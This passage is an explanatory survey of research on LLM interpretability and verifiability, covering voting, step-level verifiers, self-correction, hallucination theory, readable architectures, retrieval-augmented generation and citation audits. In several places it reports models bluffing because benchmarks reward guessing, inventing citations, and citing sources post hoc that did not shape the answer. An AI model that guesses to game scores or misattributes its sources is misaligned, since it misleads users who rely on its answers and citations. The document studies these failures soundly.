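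Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though mainly for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Text doesn't come in such columns, and nobody has found a short set of rules for continuing a sentence, so the COMPAS result is weak evidence about LLMs. Her objection to explanations added afterwards applies better to them. If an explanation matches a model's behaviour 90 per cent of the time, nobody can tell whether a particular case is in the other 10 per cent.

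### Asking the same model five times

Meanwhile, developers kept improving their models' performance. Bigger models scored higher, as Chinchilla had on multiple-choice questions, and human feedback made models follow instructions more reliably. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on problems such as algebra without further training.

Self-consistency builds on chain-of-thought prompting. The user samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent attempts has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least three of them are right is

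$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} \, 0.6^k \, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$

so voting raises accuracy from 60 to 68 per cent. With more attempts it would approach 100.

Voting helps less in practice because the attempts come from one model, which tends to get the same questions wrong each time. Suppose each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest, so the average is still 60 per cent. A majority vote of five attempts gets 99 per cent of the easier half right but only 16 per cent of the harder half, because voting makes the more likely answer win more often, whether it is right or wrong. The overall score is about 58 per cent, slightly worse than a single attempt.

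*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the gain from majority voting on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school word problems. GPT-3.5 got 76.7 per cent right with one attempt, 82.5 per cent with three and 88.2 per cent with nine. If the nine attempts had been independent, a majority would have been correct about 96 per cent of the time. The improvement is still large for a method that needs only more computing time.

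Voting doesn't explain the answer, though, because it counts only final answers and ignores the reasoning. Nine chains of thought could agree on 42 for nine different reasons. Agreement between attempts does give a user a rough idea of how stable the answer is, which a single fluent reply doesn't.

### Checking every step

A second model can choose between attempts more carefully than a vote can. Developers usually trained such a verifier on solutions labeled by whether the final answer was correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of methods applied after training, points out that this rewards the verifier for approving faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

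In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on the steps instead, a method called process supervision. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems with one step per line, and people labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The OpenAI team showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, since it had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels for randomly chosen solutions.

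The verifier learned to predict the chance $p_i$ that each step was correct. The score of a whole solution is the chance that every step is:

$\text{score} = \prod_i p_i$

Five steps at 0.95 each multiply to a score of 0.77. Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 give 0.29, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score even when the other steps rate highly. The program generates many solutions and picks the one with the highest score.

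The system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of difficult competition problems, choosing from up to 1,860 attempts per problem. Lightman and colleagues also tested it on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 attempts per question.

| Exam | Majority vote | Verifier trained on final answers | Verifier trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
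| AP Chemistry | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All questions | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The AMC row shows that a verifier is worth using on hard problems. When most attempts are wrong, a vote among them will usually be wrong too, but a good verifier can still pick out a correct solution that appears in only a few.

The two verifiers in the table learned from different data, so comparing them isn't quite fair. In a smaller experiment with matched data, training on steps still did clearly better. An earlier study by Uesato and others had found little difference on school-level problems, so the advantage may depend on how hard the mathematics is or how many labels there are. The score of 78.2 per cent counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

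Labelling steps by hand is expensive. According to *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024), several later systems produce the labels automatically by Monte Carlo estimation. Roughly, a program has the model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Step-by-step checking has also spread beyond competition problems. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system for questions about financial reports in which a checker validates the intermediate arithmetic and the source of each citation, without access to the correct answers.

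Of these methods, process supervision comes closest to offering an explanation, because it marks where a solution goes wrong. This helps someone check the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the written steps produced the answer.

### Asking the model to check itself

It would take even less effort if a model could find its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. In one version, the program used the known correct answer to stop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

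| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

Earlier papers had reported gains like those in the last column, but these are weak evidence of self-correction because the models were told which answers were wrong and allowed to try again. Anyone could improve on a multiple-choice test that way. Without that help, every score in the table fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the word problems, and when it did switch, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

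Some of the drop in accuracy came from the prompt itself, because asking a model to report serious problems suggests that there are some. When Huang and colleagues used a milder prompt, asking GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score on GSM8K still fell, but only from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other. The debaters scored 83.0 per cent after nine responses, while a simple vote over nine answers scored 88.2.

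Schwartz had tried the same remedy when he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. Asking a model to check its answer helps little if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites work in which the best models of the time could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. It lists people, external tools and other models as outside sources of feedback. Not everyone accepted the negative findings, as the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) shows. The models that Huang and colleagues tested also predate reasoning models, which are rewarded in training for correct final answers, so training can reinforce catching errors along the way.

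### Why models still guess

Better performance has been enough for people who only wanted correct answers to contest problems, even without an explanation of how the models find them. In 2023, the best method in *Let's Verify Step by Step* got about half of the AMC questions right, after 100 attempts at each. The best models of late 2026 solve school contest problems easily, and mathematicians now test them on research problems.

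Invented facts have been harder to get rid of. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each made up a different title for his doctoral thesis.

The paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, gives a statistical reason for this. Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because a model that produces only true statements has in effect sorted the true from the false. Kalai and colleagues turn any model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. They imagine testing the classifier on a mixture, half true statements and half random false ones. Then

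$\text{err} \geq 2 \, \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of true statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 70 per cent are true, for example.

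If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can do no better than give the one true date and the 364 false ones a probability of 1/365 each. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. With no calibration error, the formula gives a minimum of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, for the share of the model's guesses that are false. The actual share is 364 out of 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

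Facts that appear only once in the training data are nearly as difficult for a model. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, and it mentions the $5,000 fine in its opening paragraphs. The docket number of an obscure court decision is much like a birthday, because it follows no pattern and a model may have seen it once or never. The theory therefore explains well why ChatGPT would invent docket numbers, but not why it invented that particular one or why it called the dead man in the case Varghese.

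A finished assistant can still avoid hallucinating by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for discouraging this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One admits ignorance on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets 6 right and scores 76, but gives 24 false answers. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 52.

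Kalai and colleagues want the most influential benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few special tests for hallucination leaves the main incentive in place. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which they quote, says that hallucination benchmarks have struggled to catch on. New scoring might not be enough, though, because customers may also prefer an assistant that always has an answer, at least until one of its answers leads to legal trouble.

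If a test rewards bluffing, a model can score higher while making more false statements. This matters for the argument from medicine, in which a leaderboard score is supposed to stand in for the clinical trial. Users would be better served by calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Someone who knew that a citation had a 60 per cent chance of being real would look it up. Yet the training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant made its calibration worse.

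### Does a readable model have to be a worse one?

If neither scores nor explanations added afterwards are enough, developers could follow Rudin's advice and build a language model that people can read from the start. In May 2023, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) at Stanford tried this in *Backpack Language Models*. Their model learns 16 "sense vectors" for each word, lists of numbers that stay the same wherever the word appears. One sense of "science" points towards "fiction" and "denial", and another towards "replication" and "citation". The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far:

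$o_i = \sum_j \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j} \, C(x_j)_\ell$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is its weight. Since the weights are never negative, a sense that favours a certain next word does so in every context, to a greater or lesser extent. The researchers could edit the senses of "MacBook" so that the model wrote about it as a product of HP.

The Backpack needed 170 million parameters to predict web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. It also took longer to train and did worse on BLiMP, a test of grammar, with 76.3 per cent against 81.9, though it did better on two other tests. Part of the model is still unreadable, because an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters computes the weight given to each sense. A reader can see that the "fiction" sense of "science" affected the next word, but not why the model gave it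 so much weight.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the rest of the network easier to interpret. During training they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections for a researcher to follow. The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

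The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit removed, but removing only the circuit badly damaged its performance.

A second circuit is the best argument here for wanting an explanation as well as a good score. The model has to close nested lists, and it tracks the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues saw that a long list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would fail. The model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long lists, a weakness that a perfect score on short lists would not have revealed.

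But the researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. For a given number of parameters, making the weights sparser also made the models worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models were both more readable and better at predicting code, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the same limit and a much higher training cost. In a smaller advance, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

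In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a model with 8 billion parameters. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the training data. An automated system labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and the model learned to predict these labels as well as the text. Just before its output, the model splits its activations into labelled concepts, concepts it learned without labels and a remainder. Each possible token's score is the exact sum of these parts' contributions.

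Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report, that building in the concepts lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't grow as models get bigger. They compared models with and without the concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power. If the pattern held for the largest models, Rudin would be right about language as well. But the benchmark table on the company's web page of the same title (2026) is less flattering than the company's summary. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent on seven tests, while six models of similar size average about 58 and the best of them averages 67.3. The others used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, but it does show that nobody has yet built a leading model this way.

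The explanations need outside testing too. Guide Labs calls *Steerling-8B* "not a fully transparent model". In a post about it on the forum GreaterWrong, the writer worries that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts having any real effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this worry, because each concept's contribution does change the scores. But it doesn't guarantee that the direction labelled "Mediterranean cuisine" carries only that, or show how the earlier layers arrived at the concept. Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves with model size, but one of their measures is how accurately the model predicts the concept labels, which is what they trained it to do. The link to training data is a search for text that the output resembles, which doesn't establish that the text caused the output.

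### Explanations as lessons

Explanations can also improve performance directly. In June 2023, Microsoft researchers presented Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters. They asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to explain their answers step by step, and trained Orca on the explanations. Earlier small models had mostly imitated short replies from larger models, and picked up the larger models' style more than their ability.

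An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for training. If GPT-4 reaches an answer one way but writes down different, sound reasoning, a smaller model can learn the written reasoning. The same text would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how GPT-4 works. Orca's training therefore gives developers a reason to collect explanations that are correct and easy to follow, but no particular reason to check whether they describe how GPT-4 reached its answers.

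## Does retrieval show where an answer comes from?

A model that answers from its parameters gives the reader no source to check, however accurate it is. In *Augmented Language Models*, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) surveyed attempts to supplement models with aids such as documents, search engines and other software. They concluded that these additions could make models easier to interpret and reduce gaps in their knowledge. They expected a model's ability to cite the sources it had used in its answer to be critical.

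They found surprisingly little evidence that looking up documents makes a model more truthful, partly because so much on the web is false. The evidence for calculators was clearer, since they plainly make a model's arithmetic more reliable. They also warned that an answer produced with outside help may look more authoritative and still be wrong.

Anyone can check whether a source agrees with an answer by reading both, but that doesn't show whether the model used the source to produce the answer. The system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name computed its probabilities in a way that could partly show whether it had used a source.

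### One passage at a time

Retrieval augmentation means fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model along with the question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) first split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. A neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. They computed these embeddings once, before the system received any questions.

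A second encoder turns the question into a list of the same length. To score a passage, the program multiplies the passage's list by the question's, number by number, and adds up the products. Training adjusts the question encoder so that helpful passages score highly, and an index lets the program find the best five or ten without scoring all 21 million. The program then turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula used for tokens, so scores of 2.79, 2.10 and 1.00 become probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Many later systems also rerank the passages before giving them to the model, and *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) includes this stage in its description of a typical system.

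In the last step, generation, a language model reads the question together with one passage and computes how probable the answer is. It does this separately for each passage, and the program combines the results:

$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \; p(y \mid x, z)$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $z$ runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the probability of the passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. With three passages, the sum might look like this:

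| Passage | Probability of the passage | Probability of the answer given the passage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.61 |

Passage A supplies 0.54 of the 0.61, or 89 per cent. This share comes directly from the arithmetic that produced the answer, so nobody has to ask the model which passage mattered.

The share alone can still mislead. If the model already knew the answer and gave it a probability of 0.9 with any passage, A would get a share of 60 per cent just for ranking first in the search, although the answer didn't depend on A. The third column of the table would show this, since all its entries would be the same. That column is therefore more useful than the share, and it can be filled in only because the model read the passages separately.

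Lewis and colleagues also built a version that recalculates the sum for every token, so that different words can draw on different passages. They had it write a clue for the quiz show Jeopardy! whose answer was Hemingway. One retrieved passage mentioned "The Sun Also Rises" and another mentioned "A Farewell to Arms". Each passage had a large share when the model began to write the title it mentioned, but the shares evened out after the first word or so. This suggested that the model could finish the titles from its parameters, and when the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to a model without any passages, it completed the title.

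In another experiment, the researchers tested how far the answers depended on the documents. They listed 82 political offices, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the model who held each office, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other.

| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct for 2016 leaders (%) | Correct for 2018 leaders (%) |
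|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70 | 4 |
| 2018 | 12 | 68 |

The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the change in the answers must have come from the documents. Replacing documents also takes much less computation than retraining a model to fix outdated knowledge. Retrieval improved accuracy too. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system got 44.5 per cent right, compared with 34.5 per cent for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval. The parameters still contributed, because the system got 11.8 per cent right on questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

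### Everything in one prompt

Most chat systems of 2023 used a simpler method. The program put all the retrieved documents into the prompt, one after another, and the model wrote its answer after processing them all. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Lost in the Middle* and say it underlies commercial products such as Bing Chat.

Putting the retrieved passages in a single prompt lets a model use them together, which it can't do if it reads each one separately. To work out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it may need dates from two different passages. A single prompt also works with a model that outsiders can reach only over the internet.

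The drawback is that this removes the third column of the table. The model computes the probability of its answer given A, B and C together, which doesn't show how probable the answer would have been given A alone. Someone could delete the passages one at a time and rerun the model, as leave-one-out does with words, but that can miss a passage whose facts also appear in another.

The prompt tells the model to cite its sources, and the model puts a number in brackets after a sentence, generating it the same way as any other token. A reader might take the number to show that the source supports the sentence, that the model used the source to write it, or why the model chose that source over the others. Comparing the sentence with the source can establish only whether the source supports it. To find out whether the model used the source, somebody has to change the source and see what happens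 to the answer. Explaining why the model chose it requires examining both the search and the model.

### Does the source support the sentence?

Researchers tested support first, because people can judge it by reading. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four products that answered questions with citations. They sent each product 1,450 queries in February and March 2023, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people judged the replies.

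The audit introduced two measures. Citation recall is the proportion of statements about the world that their citations fully support, with each sentence counting as one statement. Citation precision is the proportion of citations that support the sentence they belong to:

$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{partial}}}{N}$

$N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{\text{partial}}$ is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

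Suppose a reply has four sentences and five citations. The first sentence has one citation, which fully supports it. The second gives the year a bridge opened and what it cost, citing one page for the year and another for the cost. The third cites two irrelevant pages, and the fourth cites nothing. Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations help support their sentences, so precision is 60 per cent.

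These are the results of the audit, with the judges' average rating of how helpful the replies were:

| Search engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

About half of the sentences lacked full support from citations, and a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat lowered the average considerably. In the other three engines, an average of 65 per cent of sentences were fully supported, which is still low for products whose main selling point was that users could check the answers.

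The judges liked YouChat's replies best, although these had the worst citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and helpfulness, but the averages for the four engines are enough to reproduce it. Four products whose helpfulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 of a point are weak evidence of a general rule.

Their explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited, and copied text is nearly always accurate to its source. But when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were good but its answer was useless. An engine that strays further from its sources has more room both to address the question and to make claims the sources don't support.

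Neither measure tests whether a sentence is true. If a web page is wrong and the engine reports it accurately, the citation counts as correct. Liu, Zhang and Liang call the property they measured verifiability because it lets readers check the source and judge for themselves, though they concede that many readers may not bother.

Human judges also took about four minutes to check each reply with citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the checking with a benchmark called ALCE, which uses a second model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A sentence counts towards recall if its cited passages together imply it. A citation counts against precision, as irrelevant, if its passage does not imply the sentence and the other cited passages do. The automatic verdicts matched those of human judges 85.1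 per cent of the time for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision.

The Princeton team tested ChatGPT with five passages in the prompt. Its citation recall was 73.6 per cent on ambiguous factual questions, 51.1 per cent on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, and 20.5 per cent on questions whose answer is a list, such as the films of the actress Gong Li. GPT-4, though more capable, scored lower on the first two sets and reached only 25.9 per cent on the third.

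One simple improvement was to sample four answers and keep the one with the highest automatic recall score. In the sample that people also judged, this raised ChatGPT's automatic score on the ambiguous questions from 75.3 to 83.9 per cent, but recall as judged by people rose only from 74.7 to 79.3 per cent. Roughly half of the automatic gain came from selecting answers that suited the checking model.

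*Self-RAG* (2023) trained the model that writes the answer to do the checking itself, by producing special tokens alongside its ordinary text. One type of token shows whether to fetch passages, and another marks a passage as relevant or irrelevant. A third marks each piece of the answer as fully, partially or not supported by the passage, and a fourth rates how useful the response is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a related method called Corrective RAG, in which a separate evaluator grades the documents and turns to a web search if none is good enough.

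Models had done badly at checking their own reasoning, but checking an answer against a passage is easier because the passage gives the model something outside its own answer to compare with. A reader can also repeat the comparison. But the support grade is the model's own judgement of how well the passage supports its answer, and it does not show that the passage led the model to write that answer.

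### Did the model use the source?

ALCE shows that a passage can support an answer even if the model did not use it to write the answer. In one test, ChatGPT answered from memory, without seeing any passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The attached passages fully supported 26.7 per cent of the sentences on the ambiguous factual questions and 15.5 per cent on the Reddit questions, and those citations were correct by the usual measure.

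Answers written without passages were about as good as ChatGPT's answers with passages on the factual questions, and better on the Reddit questions. Irrelevant passages could distract the model. A developer who wanted accurate answers with some citations might well prefer to add the citations after the answer was written, and readers would have no way of telling that they had been added later.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful if the model received the source, the source supports the statement, and the source causally affected the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites the first document may have taken the answer from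 it. It may also have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. If the model matches words carelessly, it may even cite the document about nightlife.

They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere had trained specifically to answer with sources. First, they had it answer questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added phrase states no fact about penguins, so a model that cited the altered document for it was probably just matching words.

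| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase (%) |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12 |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57 |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55 |

These percentages cover only the cases where the model wrote the same phrase again, which it did 63 to 70 per cent of the time. The experiment measured how often a planted phrase misled Command R+ in the kind of document where it was most likely to do so. It doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. The share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful remains unknown and could be much lower.

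The experiment also covers only one model, Command R+, which works in an unusual way. Cohere's template has it decide which documents to cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with them. It is not very surprising that citations added in a second pass depend on matching words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. They could verify this only by examining the model's activations.

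I think the definition is more useful than the percentage, because it turns "the model used this source" into a claim someone can test. If the relevant information in the source changes, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. Lewis and colleagues had done a version of this test by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another, and most of the answers changed as they should. But their result covers 82 questions together, and a user wants to know about one citation. For a single citation, the test can miss real use, because a model that has also memorised the fact may give the same answer when the source changes.

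A user who opens the source and finds the statement there may reasonably not care how the model got it. Faithfulness matters more to whoever maintains the system. Suppose a clinic replaces its guideline on the dose of a drug. A model that had been reading the old guideline will probably give the new dose, but one that had been answering from memory, and citing the guideline because the two agreed, may keep giving the old dose. Checking whether the sources supported the answers would not have revealed this problem before the change, because all the citations were correct then.

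### Why that source?

The source behind a sentence depends on two separate steps. A search retrieves a handful of passages from millions, and the model then uses only some of them.

The search that Lewis and colleagues used is nearly as hard to interpret as the model. A passage ranks first because multiplying its embedding by the question's gives the largest result, but the individual numbers in an embedding have no labels. An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, so a person can see why a passage came first. Whether switching to BM25 reduces accuracy depends on the questions. When the researchers made the switch, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0 to 31.8 per cent, but on a task of checking claims against Wikipedia it rose slightly, from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent, perhaps because the claims were full of names that an exact match can find.

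The order of retrieved passages in a prompt can matter as much as their content. Liu, Lin and colleagues took 2,655 Google queries and gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages for each, exactly one of which contained the answer. They changed only that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and fell when it was in the middle.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo the difference could exceed 20 percentage points. The model answered 56.1 per cent of questions correctly with no passages and 88.3 per cent when it received only the right one. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored below 56.1 per cent, which means it did worse with the correct source in its input than with no passages.

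The researchers tested whether training on instructions was the cause, since instructions usually come at the start of a prompt, but a base model without that training showed the same pattern. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passages, so that the model knew what to look for as it read. This gave near-perfect results on an artificial task, finding one random code in a list of up to 300, but hardly helped with real questions. Adding more passages did little either, as going from 20 to 50 improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 per cent.

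*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long prompts many did better with the middle than with the beginning. The shape of the curve had changed, but position still affected performance, at least for the models of 2024.

Both studies measured whether models answered correctly, not which passages they cited. Their results still give a reason to doubt that the passage a model used was the best one available. If two passages disagree about a date, the model may follow the one nearer the end. The citation would be correct, and could be faithful, but it wouldn't show the reader that the other passage gave a different date.

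### What later audits found

AI products with citations became far more common after 2023, and audits continued to find problems with them. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of the answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent.

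Those figures can't be compared with the ones from 2023 to show progress or decline, because they count whole answers rather than sentences, and one bad sentence makes a long answer count as faulty. The study still shows that sources remained a weak point in products that millions of people used for news.

Accurate citation matters more for research agents, which plan a search, read many pages and write a long report, often using several models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compiles results from two benchmarks. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78 per cent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system reached only 65 per cent for citation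 quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the lower scores on DRACO don't mean that agents got worse.

Neither score shows whether every cited address exists. The paper treats this as a separate problem from whether a real page supports the claim, and checks the addresses that commercial models and research agents give. Researchers still had reason to test for nonexistent sources three years after "Varghese".

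Citations can also be lost or changed when one model uses another's notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which some models do the research and write notes, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a note but left out its citation of Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders. In another, a note attributed figures on how central banks manage their reserves to one World Bank document, but the report cited a different one.

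These faults are easier to trace than most of what happens inside a single model, because the notes are text that somebody can read in order. An investigator can see that the researcher had the right source and the orchestrator lost it. The notes recover some of the record that disappeared when developers began to put everything into one prompt, but they cover only the steps between models. It is still unclear why the orchestrator swapped one World Bank document for another.

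*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should build research agents around this kind of record. Every key claim would link to the specific evidence for it, and the system would show where sources contradict each other. The paper rejects a log of the agent's actions as a substitute, since a reader cannot tell from a list of 200 opened pages which one supports a given sentence. It also argues that checking should be quick. Judges in 2023 needed four minutes to check one short reply, and at that rate a report fifty times as long would take more than three hours.

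## Do tools make a model's work checkable?

A calculation is quicker to check than a citation because anyone can run it again. If a model passes 347 × 286 to a calculator, the result is 99,242 every time. The call also leaves a record of its inputs and output. Written reasoning is a weaker record, since a model can write steps that had no effect on its answer.

A record of a calculation doesn't show why the model multiplied two particular numbers, or whether they were the right ones. In 2022 and 2023 researchers connected models to tools in several ways, some of which let a reader check more of the work than others.

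### Learning when to call

In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta trained the open model GPT-J to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. After seeing a few examples for each tool, the model inserted candidate calls into ordinary web text, so nobody had to mark by hand where they should go. A program then ran the calls and kept the ones whose results helped the model predict the words that followed.

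It measured this with the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability. For each candidate, the program calculated the loss on the next five tokens, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It did so without the call, with the call but no result, and with both. It kept the call if

$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\, L_{\text{call only}}) - L_{\text{call and result}} \geq \tau$

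where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers chose for each tool. One text read "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", and the model inserted a call to divide 400 by 1,400 just before "29%". Suppose the loss is 2.0 without the call, 1.9 with the call but no result, and 0.7 with the result, and the threshold is 1.0. The gain is 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2, so the program keeps the call. A gain of 1.2 means that the typical probability of the next tokens is about 3.3 times as high.

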